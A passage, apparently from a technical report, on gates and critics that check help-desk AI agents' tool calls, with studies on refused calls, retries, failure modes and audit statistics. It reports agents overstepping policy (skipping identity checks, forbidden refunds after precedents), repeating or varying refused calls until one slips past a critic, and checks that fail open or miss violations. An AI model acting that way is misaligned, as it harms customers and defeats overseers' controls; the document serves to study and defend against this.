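Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step only reorganised that information, and the improvement from it might be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer violations to 3.8 points more).

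Even the best version would be tiresome in normal use. If 1% of 1,000 requests were wrong and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, they would stop about eight wrong actions and 141 legitimate ones. In practice, reviewers would probably approve more of both the wrong and the legitimate actions, because they would rarely see a violation.

The remedy is to ask less often. Code can rehearse every write and reject the clear errors, and the software can ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses effect labels that make these actions easy to find, and it instructs its agents to confirm only irreversible ones. Help-desk customers are unlikely to tire of confirming actions, since most conversations contain only one or two writes. Employees who approve refunds all day are more likely to. Airports face the same problem with baggage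 screeners, and their software sometimes inserts an image of a fake weapon into an X-ray to see whether the screener notices. A company could slip a few requests with known errors into the approval queue and count how many its employees catch.

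## Handling a refused call

If a gate blocks the refund call, the airline doesn't pay out $1.92, but the customer still has no travel credit. Whether the customer gets the credit depends on what the agent does next.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) used a critic with a checklist to screen tool calls from six assistants in 1,242 conversations with honest users. The critic blocked 374 calls, of which 322 were legitimate. The agents later got 175 of the legitimate calls through by completing a missing step, such as asking for confirmation. The other 147 never went through, and 100 of the 101 conversations containing them failed. Overall, 174 conversations failed with the critic and 91 without it, so those 100 failures more than account for the increase.

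### Choosing a response

A gate or critic can respond to a bad call in several ways:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | A reason would reveal private facts | The booking belongs to a stranger |
| Reason | The agent can work out the remedy | "This payment allows refunds only to the original card" |
| Reason and next step | One known step is missing | "Read the reservation, then call again" |
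| Automatic correction | Another form of the value means the same thing | "4 March 2026" becomes 2026-03-04 |
| Question to the customer | Only the customer knows the answer | "Would you like a refund or travel credit?" |
| A person | The rule allows exceptions, or the check can't decide | Compensation above $500 |
| Stopping | Nothing would make the call right | The airline has already paid the refund |

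Sankar and colleagues sorted LeanGuard's 1,613 policy denials by what each call would have needed:

| What the call needed | Denials | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 | Reason and next step |
| Different argument values | 252 | Correction or question |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | Reason and next step |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Question |
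| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | Stop and say so |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | Stop and explain |

Retrying is useless for the denials in the last two rows, which make up 21% of the total. An agent that receives only "call refused" can't tell these denials from the others.

### What a reason adds

LeanGuard can return a bare denial or a denial with feedback. The feedback lists the broken rules and the evidence, and adds a plain-language hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Sankar and colleagues ran both versions on the same 278 tasks with five models:

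| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |

The rise in recovered actions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The recovery rate is still low, partly because many of these actions should never have run.

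Task success was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points higher with feedback than with a bare denial for four of the five models, but the overall gain of two points could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2% with feedback. Feedback probably wasn't the cause, since in 35 of the 43 tasks that only the bare-denial version solved, the agent with feedback never received a denial.

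The feedback message for a refused call is best written at the same time as the rule. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) stores a decision and a feedback message with each rule, and the gate returns the message in place of a tool result. The wording needs care because it can suggest an answer to the agent. If a refused cancellation returns "the reason must be illness or weather", the agent may try again with "illness". The message "Ask the customer for the reason" avoids this problem.

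### Correcting the call automatically

LeanGuard also has an experimental repair function. Given a denied call with arguments x, it searches a list of up to 32 candidate edits for an x′ that meets two conditions:

EditOK(x, x′) and D(x′) = allow

EditOK is a rule that defines which edits preserve the user's intent, and D is the gate's decision. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the function can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The function returns an edit only with a machine-checked proof that the policy permits the new call.

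Sankar and colleagues replayed the recorded denials through this search. It repaired 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change with a card instead of a travel certificate.

The agents never received the repairs, so the effect on customers is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The repairs were therefore often what the task needed, although the agents that found them may also have been doing better in general.

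A proof that the policy permits a call doesn't show that the customer wants it. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so a customer who asked for a refund to a forbidden card might prefer either. Switching a payment from a certificate to a card makes the customer spend real money.

Software can safely change the form of a value, but it should rarely change the meaning:

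| Edit | Safe without asking? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "4 March 2026" to 2026-03-04 | Yes | It is the same day |
| k7q2md to K7Q2MD | Yes, if codes ignore case | It is the same booking |
| 04/03 to 2026-03-04 | No | The customer may mean 3 April |
| $600 of compensation to the $500 limit | No | The customer loses $100, and no manager sees the case |
| "Bob" to the closest saved recipient | No | The money may go to the wrong person |

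After a safe edit, the gate should show the agent the call that ran. Otherwise, the agent may describe the original call to the customer. For other edits, the gate can include the proposed change in its refusal and let the agent ask the customer. In one test, an agent requested payment of a phone bill that was not yet overdue, and the repair function proposed the customer's overdue bill instead. The suggestion was good, but the customer should decide which bill to pay.

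### Agents that repeat the refused call

Feedback helped LeanGuard's smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) least. The model repeated the same call after 22% of denials, whether or not the denial included a reason. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers a likely explanation, based on tests of six models with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write a particular wrong call before trying it, and again after the conversation contained the call and its error message. If π is the model's probability, C the conversation, a the call and o the error message, the benefit of the feedback is

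G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o)

A useful error message makes a model less likely to repeat the failed call, so G should be positive, but it was negative for all six models. When Gumaan compared four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54% after it failed.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded". About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it comes from the model's tendency to copy the call's text from the conversation. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat more likely, as did a second failure.

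Gumaan then let a model with 0.5 billion parameters attempt 24 office tasks, with six ways of handling failed calls:

| Method | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat calls | 24% | 58% |
| Delete the failed call and try again | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
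| Keep the call, but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Description and block | 7% | 33% |

Deleting the failed call was the worst option because the model always picked its most likely next word, so the same conversation led to the same call. Some randomness in the model's choices would reduce this problem. The methods that best prevented repeats didn't help the model solve more tasks, since a model this small makes many other mistakes. The instruction did, but it had no clear effect on repeats, and Gumaan doesn't know why it helped.

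Larger models may not have this problem, since the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, but Gumaan tested none above 1.7 billion parameters. An easy precaution for a company with a small model is to describe the refused call in the conversation instead of quoting it, for example "refund attempt 1 refused: the customer has not confirmed the amount".

### An accurate alarm can still do harm

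Larger models can also react badly to an interruption. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict from each step whether an agent's run would fail. It was accurate. Given a random step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it rated the first as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. These are the success rates without and with the critic:

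| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several sources | 57.0 → 53.3% | 70.3 → 70.3% | 64.0 → 38.0% |
| General assistant tasks | 18.9 → 14.5% | 34.4 → 23.3% | 46.7 → 13.3% |
| Simulated household tasks | 5.8 → 7.9% | 14.7 → 15.8% | 16.1 → 16.6% |

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that intervening rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

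p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a 50-task trial on the household benchmark, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervening would help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. Qwen3-8B failed 89%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. With the same r and d, an agent that fails 30% of its tasks would lose about 36 points.

Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on its way to a right answer. On the question benchmark, Qwen3-8B solved 51% of tasks with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. Longer explanations raised Qwen3-8B's success from 49.7% to 54.0% but cut MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%, and both models did better with no critic.

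Unlike this critic, a gate on write calls can name the rule that a call breaks, and stopping a forbidden payment is worthwhile even if the task then fails. But the formula still describes the effect on task success, so even an accurate check may not improve task success. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), on coding agents, recommends giving both versions the same number of attempts in such comparisons, because otherwise a check may get credit for what a plain retry would have achieved.

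### Stating the next step before the agent errs

PolicyGuide, by Kang and colleagues, can make refusals unnecessary because it tells the agent the next required step in advance. Its map of the policy has 104 to 158 steps per help desk, each with a condition that shows when it is complete. At each customer message, the critic does the following:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and finds the stored position of each on the map.
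2. It checks the condition at that position against the conversation and the tool results, and moves forward while the conditions hold.
3. It stops at the first unmet condition and tells the agent what to do about it.
4. Ordinary code saves the new positions, so the critic doesn't have to remember them.

If a customer asks for a particular flight and the agent is about to book it immediately, the critic first has the agent ask for the customer's user ID, look up the profile, search for the flight, work out baggage and insurance, and get a confirmation. The critic authorises the booking only after these steps.

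These are the pass^4 results with GPT-5.4 as both agent and critic, next to those of PolicyGuard, and the average length of a conversation:

| Help desk | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | Time without and with PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 36 → 210 s |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 35 → 194 s |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 46 → 248 s |

The retail gain is too small to distinguish from chance, and so is PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks. The telecom gain is far larger, because the telecom policy often prescribes the order of the steps. Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecom agents had both fixed the fault and followed the whole procedure. The agents did both in 56% of runs with PolicyGuide, 13% with PolicyGuard and 18% with no check.

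The method costs more than PolicyGuard and makes conversations more than five times as long, so it is suited mainly to procedures with many ordered steps. The critic can also abandon a task too early. In 10 of the 18 telecom runs that failed in one test, its feedback to the agent was to transfer the customer to a person, although the policy offered a repair.

### Limiting retries

An agent that keeps retrying refused calls wastes the customer's time and may eventually get a wrong call past a critic. If a critic misses 8% of wrong calls and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one wrong call gets through is 22% after three attempts (1 − 0.92³) and 34% after five. A gate returns the same result for the same call, but an agent can still vary the arguments until one version passes.

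*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives the agent brief feedback after each blocked action and a fixed number of retries. A cap also needs a rule for what counts as a retry. When Gumaan blocked one model from repeating a failed call, it wrote the same call again with pieces of the error message attached as an extra argument. Comparing calls exactly would miss this, so the gate should count refusals for the same tool, record and rule:

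```
after_refusal(call, rule, log):
    if nothing could make this action permissible:
        return STOP and tell the agent why
    if log has 2 refusals for the same tool, record and rule:
        return PERSON
    if log has the same call
       and no relevant fact has changed since:
        return "nothing has changed" + the next step
    return the reason + the next step
```

The third test has an exception for new facts because a repeated call is sometimes right, as when an agent gets the customer's confirmation after a refusal. An agent that guesses at identifiers names a new record each time, so the gate should count "no such record" refusals by tool and rule alone. The limit of two is a guess, and a company should adjust it after checking how often later attempts succeed.

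### Approvals after a failure

After a refusal, the agent often changes the call, and the customer's earlier approval may not cover the new one. For example, if the customer agreed to pay with a gift card but its balance is too low, the agent needs new approval before it charges a credit card, even if the price is the same.

A gate that stores each approval for one exact call already catches a changed call, because it matches no stored approval. If the call never ran and the agent repeats it unchanged, the earlier approval can still apply.

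Asking the customer to confirm again after every refused call would be simpler, but a customer who has to confirm the same booking three times because of a formatting error will probably stop reading the question.

### When the check itself crashes

A gate can fail because a lookup times out or its code has a bug. LeanGuard fails closed and refuses the call, as it does when data is missing. MetaPermit also refuses any call for which its model returns an invalid or incomplete answer. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open, recording the error and letting the call run, so that a bug in a gate wouldn't cause new false blocks. PolicyGuide also fails open. In a stress test, its critic crashed after blocking an unauthorised write, and all 13 retries went through.

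The better choice depends on the tool. A crashed check provides no information, so the earlier test of whether a gate is worth using simplifies to the share v of wrong calls, the harm H from one of them and the cost B of a false block. Failing closed is better when

v × H > (1 − v) × B

If 2% of calls are wrong, blocking a call whose check crashed is worthwhile only if a wrong call is more than 49 times as harmful as a false block. A large refund may well meet that condition, but a seat change probably doesn't. The true threshold may be lower, because unusual calls are more likely both to crash a check and to be wrong.

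A company can often avoid the choice by rerunning the check and, if that fails, passing the call to a person. This doesn't work in a long outage, when every write call would end up in the queue for human review, so the company should decide in advance which tools to switch off.

Whether the software allows or refuses a call when the check crashes, it should record the crash, because otherwise a call that ran unchecked looks the same in the log as one that passed. It should also tell the agent that the check crashed. If it returns only "refused", the agent may tell a customer with a valid claim that the policy forbids the refund.

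## Measuring the errors that remain

Some wrong calls will run even if every check works and the agent handles every refusal well. A company needs to know how many so it can decide whether its checks are good enough and notice when they get worse.

### Rates for one check and for two

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 write calls, of which 100 are wrong. A gate stops 60 of the wrong calls and 18 of the 900 correct ones. These rates describe its performance:

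- Recall is the share of wrong calls that the gate stops, here 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of its refusals that are right, 60 of 78, or 77%.
- The false-block rate is the share of correct calls that it stops, 18 of 900, or 2%.
- Residual error is the share of wrong calls that still run. It is 40 of 1,000 proposed calls (4.0%) or 40 of 922 executed calls (4.3%).

The residual per proposed call measures how much harm gets through for a given amount of work. The residual per executed call measures how likely a change in the records is to be wrong, which is what an auditor sees. Blocking more correct calls raises the residual per executed call even if no more errors get through.

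Now add a critic that stops half of the wrong calls that reach it and 5% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 900 |
| Stopped by the gate | 60 | 18 |
| Stopped by the critic | 20 | 44 |
| Executed | 20 | 838 |

The number of wrong calls that still get through falls to 20 of 858 executed calls, or 2.3%. Together the two checks have a recall of 80% and a false-block rate of 6.9%. The critic's precision is only 31%, partly because the gate has already removed most of the wrong calls.

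The calculation depends on what "half" refers to. If r₁ is the gate's recall and r₂ is the critic's recall on the calls that the gate missed, the combined recall is

R = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

Testing the critic alone on all 1,000 calls doesn't show how many of the gate's misses it would catch. Suppose it catches 50 of the 100 wrong calls. If the gate catches those same 50, r₂ is zero and 40 wrong calls run among 878, or 4.6%. If the critic's 50 include all 40 that the gate misses, no wrong calls run. Multiplying the two miss rates (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) gives the correct share of wrong calls that run only if the critic catches the same fraction of the wrong calls that the gate missed as of those it caught.

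Recall is hard to measure because it requires finding the wrong calls that nobody stopped. Zhang and colleagues did this for their airline gate by running it on 80 recorded conversations from selected tasks. GPT-4.1 mini had made a wrong write in 29 of them. The gate would have stopped 21 of the 29 (72%) and fired in none of the other 51. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly lie between 54% and 85%.

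### When two checks miss the same calls

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the miss rates of separate checks multiply when the checks are layered. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a check should block, such as deleting a production database. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action.

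| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Two judges therefore let through nearly five times as many dangerous actions as multiplying their miss rates would predict. Choosing the second judge from another company did not clearly help, since errors overlapped about as much in pairs that included a DeepSeek model as in pairs of Claude models. This supports paying for a gate and one critic before adding a second.

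The text patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services, a subject they weren't written to cover. A layer that misses so many contributes little, even if its errors are independent of the other layers' errors. The checks saw each action without any conversation and looked for dangerous actions rather than honest mistakes, so the overlap between their errors may differ at a help desk.

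A better score for one layer doesn't guarantee a better system either. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth. But the expanded layer caught none of the dangerous actions that both the original layer and panels of three judges had missed.

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, meaning that a person should decide whether to block them. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing how reviews are counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company should count a review as a catch only if someone decides those cases, and should then measure that person's errors too.

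A builder also has to know which model gave each verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, and in 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name stored with each call. Without that name, a company could mistake a change of model for a change in its agent's behaviour.

### What got past NOMOS

The fullest measurement of residual error comes from the rules that NOMOS compiled for the τ²-bench help desks. Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 26B as the agent, with and without the gate, and counted the write calls that broke a rule:

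| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write calls that reached a tool | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Rate if one "yes" may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

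These rates are per executed call, but they also count writes that the tool itself rejected. The airline gate blocked another 226 attempts. If those count as proposals, the residual error rate is 3 of 342, or 0.9%.

Yu and colleagues traced almost every remaining violation to a gap in the compiled rules. All three on the airline tasks involved one clause about baggage charges. Of the 40 in retail, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never encoded, on where a refund may go and on exchanging an item for itself. Another five involved an unencoded requirement to look up the order first. The remaining 14 involved the confirmation clause, 13 of them because NOMOS had encoded the clause but had not attached it to the tool that changes a customer's address. A builder can fix such gaps one at a time, which is harder with a critic that makes scattered mistakes.

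### A low rate from few calls

Three violations in 116 calls is a small sample. For x errors in n calls, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the airline error rate is 0.9% to 7.3%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.3% to 5.5%, which includes impossible negative rates. The retail interval is 5.1% to 9.2%, which overlaps the airline interval, so it is unclear whether the gate works better for the airline.

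The same formula shows how many calls a company has to audit. If it checks 100 executed calls and finds two errors, the interval is 0.5% to 7.0%, which includes both the 2.3% and 4.6% error rates from the worked example. The company would need to audit roughly 1,000 calls from each version of the system to tell those rates apart reliably.

### Did the gate only make the agent passive?

On the airline tasks, the gated agent carried out a third as many writes as the ungated one. An agent that did nothing would have no violations, so the violation rate should be reported with safe completion, the share of runs that complete the task without a violation. Safe completion rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on these tasks.

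That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that refused every airline request could score about 48%. Llama 3.3 70B, a second agent that Yu and colleagues tested, scored 46.8% on safe completion with the gate while making only 28 writes in 250 conversations. Much of the airline gain may come from agents taking fewer harmful actions rather than completing more requests correctly.

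The retail result is more convincing, because an idle agent would fail nearly all of those tasks and the gated agent made almost as many writes as the ungated one. The gate reduced the number of successful retail runs containing a violation from 52 of 239 to 11 of 229. But in most of those 52 runs, the violation was a second change made on a single "yes". If the policy allows that, the gate's effect on safe completion is negligible, a rise from 47.1% to 47.8%.

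### Checking the checker

Yu and colleagues counted violations by replaying the recorded calls through 16 airline and 11 retail rules that they wrote by hand, separate from the rules that NOMOS enforces. A working gate always scores zero when violations are counted with the rules it enforces, as LeanGuard did.

They then audited this checker on 160 write calls, 60 that it had flagged and 100 that it had passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same calls from the conversation and the policy. The two agreed on 50.0% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

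κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that chance would produce. The result was −0.01, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Showing the judge only the clauses that the checker covers raised the result only to 0.02.

Neither side was reliably right. Yu and colleagues compared the 77 disagreements from the second test with the transcripts:

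| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong, such as a booking's age | 30 |
| Whether one "yes" covers several announced changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent had properly listed the details before the "yes" | 19 |
| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The second row is why the results table has two violation rates. The airline baseline's violation rate is 66.3% if every write needs its own confirmation and 36.8% if one confirmation can cover a batch. The gate does better than the baseline under both readings, but the second reading cuts the baseline rate nearly in half.

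The three misses, which involved the two retail clauses about refund destinations and identical exchanges, had a large effect on the measured violation rate. After Yu and colleagues added rules for these clauses to the checker, the retail rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The checker had missed more than half of the violations that got past the gate because both the checker and the gate lacked those two clauses.

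The judge also flagged 14 calls under clauses that the checker still doesn't cover, such as a ban on changing a trip's destination. A figure like 2.6% therefore measures compliance with 16 rules, not with the whole policy. An auditor who reports it should attach the list of rules.

### Right results without the required check

A benchmark that compares final records gives full marks to near misses. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without reading its record because the customer says, correctly, that they made it this morning. If the customer had misremembered the date, the cancellation would have broken the policy.

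Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often this happens. They reused the guards that ToolGuard generates, because a guard's own read calls show which facts a decision requires:

```
for each write call in a successful run:
    run the tool's guard on the call's arguments
    for each read call that the guard makes:
        if no earlier call in the run returned the same facts:
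            report a near miss
```

An equivalent read counts. A search that lists the available flights, for instance, also shows that a particular flight is available.

They tested six agents on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs each:

| Agent | Runs that broke a rule outright | Near misses, as a share of runs with a write call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 12.0% | 17.3% |
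| Kimi K2.5 | 19.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% | 8.4% |

The agent with the fewest outright violations had the most near misses, so a low violation rate doesn't show that an agent checks its facts. The check that agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status before changing a booking. How often they skipped it depends somewhat on the set-up, since the researchers added the status tool to the benchmark themselves.

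The measurement also depends on the program that searches the history. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models each write this program and compared the results with one researcher's labels on about 400 runs. Claude Sonnet 4's version matched all the labels. GPT-5.1-Codex's version found every near miss but raised so many false alarms that its measured rate was 17% to 20%, when the true rate was 7%.

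How often near misses turn into errors depends on how often customers have details wrong. If an agent skips a check in 14% of 1,000 conversations with a write, and 3% of the customers in those 140 conversations have a detail wrong, about four wrong writes follow. A benchmark whose simulated customers always give correct details would count none.

### Auditing transcripts after the fact

Reading every transcript by hand is impractical for a busy service. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a program that uses language models to read them. One model extracts rules, such as the required order of calls, from the agent's instructions. Others compare the transcript with the rules and score it from 0 to 100. The overall score can't exceed the lowest score on the most important checks, so politeness can't make up for a forbidden booking.

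Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Most violations were minor. The most common by far was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which breaks the policy but is usually harmless. A few were serious. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped the required identity check seven times, while the other two models never did.

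AgentPex can't replace an answer key. Its score for following the rules for the agent's replies ranked a random failed run below a random successful one about 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. With a cut-off of 65, that score flagged 48% of the failures. Some wrong changes to a database leave no sign in the conversation.

Each audit took about nine model calls, 139 seconds and two cents, so auditing 10,000 conversations would cost about $190. The limit is staff time to read the reports, and staff will soon stop reading them if 83% of apparently good runs have a flag. Sharma and colleagues suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates. One mistake can lower several scores, so a company should probably count serious violations by type and ignore the overall score.

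Any such audit has to match each call with its own result. *τ-bench* transcripts often reuse the IDs that link the two, so the labelling program used for *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers found the error only when they rebuilt every rule independently.

### Replaying recorded runs before a release

Continuous integration is the practice of running automated tests whenever programmers change a product. AgentTrustCI, by Gupta, applies it to agents. Each test case holds a recorded run and the expected verdict. Ordinary code checks that the agent used permitted tools and parameters, that the tool results support its answer, and that it made the calls in an acceptable order. In one case, the agent gives a correct product description but makes an extra search that the workflow forbids, which only the order check catches.

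On 55 invented cases, the three checks together rejected all 30 faulty runs and accepted all 25 good ones. Each check alone classified 35 cases correctly, but this follows from the design, since Gupta gave each one ten faults that the others could not detect. The average case took about three microseconds, so a company can run thousands on every change.

A perfect result on these cases is weak evidence about live use. Even if the 25 good runs had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 13%. More importantly, replaying old recordings tests only the checks. To find out whether a new prompt or model has made the agent worse, the company has to record new runs with it and put them through the same checks.

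When a workflow changes, correct runs start to fail the old expectations. Gupta recommends that the workflow's owner review each change to the expectations, with examples of runs that should now pass and runs that should still fail. Accepting the agent's latest behaviour as the new standard would be quicker, but it would also approve any regressions in it.

### Selected tasks inflate the gain

A study can make a check look better by testing it on tasks where agents often break rules, as when the gates of Reddy and colleagues gained 30.0 points on eight such tasks but 12.4 on all 50. The researchers split the overall gain this way:

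gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks

The gain of 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where gates fired accounts for 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall. A real airline's customers mostly ask for things they are entitled to, so gates would fire less often. If a gate fired on 2% of the airline's conversations and raised success in those by the same 19.2 points, overall success would rise by 0.4 points. The gate might still pay for itself by preventing expensive mistakes, but the airline shouldn't expect the benchmark's gain.

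### Tests with wrong or disputed answers

An answer key can be wrong even after careful correction, because some policies don't settle every case. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found seven airline tasks in τ²-bench with more than one defensible answer. For example, the policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but allows a cabin upgrade. It doesn't state whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight.

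GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at these seven tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the others. Two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven tasks. So some of the errors the benchmark reports come from a model choosing one of two reasonable readings of the policy. τ³-bench revised all seven tasks, but it did not change the policy's wording, and it gave opposite answers to two tasks that depend on the upgrade question.

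A company can have the same problem with its own test cases. If two experienced employees would decide a case differently, the policy needs another sentence before the company uses that case to evaluate a gate. Cao found no affected retail tasks, because the tools there block the doubtful actions however the agent reads the policy.

Scoring programs have bugs too. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules:

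| Benchmark | Fault |
|---|---|
| LegalBench, tax amounts | The scorer deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 |
| WorkArena++, scheduling | The task allows a gap of one hour, but the scorer allows 24 |
| TheAgentCompany, budgets | The scorer accepts a reply that reverses the budget decision, if the totals are right |
| PolicyGuardBench | Identical inputs carry opposite labels in 279 groups |

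The first fault is a hundredfold error, like confusing dollars with cents. Correcting it raised three models' scores by more than 80 points each without changing their answers. In PolicyGuardBench's stricter test set, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input will make at least 61 errors among 11,545 cases because of the conflicting labels.

Another useful test is whether the written policy supports the labels. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had a model extract the rules from its documents and a judge decide whether each compliance label followed from those rules. Only 28 of 50 did. Some of the other 22 may reflect mistakes by the judge or in the extracted rules, but a gate built from those documents would be unlikely to score well.

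### Results for newer models

Most of these measurements used models that are now at least a year old. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on single decisions about whether to act or ask first. With the policy in a structured format, none of the three attempted an unauthorised action, including in cases adapted from τ-bench, and they completed nearly all the permitted actions. This suggests that clear rules prevent most plain violations by current models, at least when the models are given all the relevant facts. Long conversations in which the agent has to look up the facts are harder.

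A result of zero also has an interval. With no errors in n calls, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looks for passes that agents did not earn. On a test of command-line work, it found no violations in 68 cases for GPT-6 Astra, though the true rate could still be as high as 5.35%. It found 3 in 67 for Claude Opus 5 and 10 in 78 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To show that fewer than 1% of calls are wrong, a company needs about 380 audited calls without an error, and about 3,800 to show that fewer than 0.1% are.

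Those calls should come from realistic sessions, because one request can affect how an agent handles the next. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on tasks such as refunds that need a manager's approval above a limit. Even recently released models became more likely to carry out a forbidden request after correctly carrying out a single earlier one. A test that starts a fresh conversation for each call would miss this effect.

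A company also cannot calculate the risk of a long session from the error rate for one request. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of requests and the requests are independent, about 40% of ten-request sessions will contain at least one violation. But an earlier request can change how the agent handles a later one, so the company has to run ten-request sessions and count the violations.
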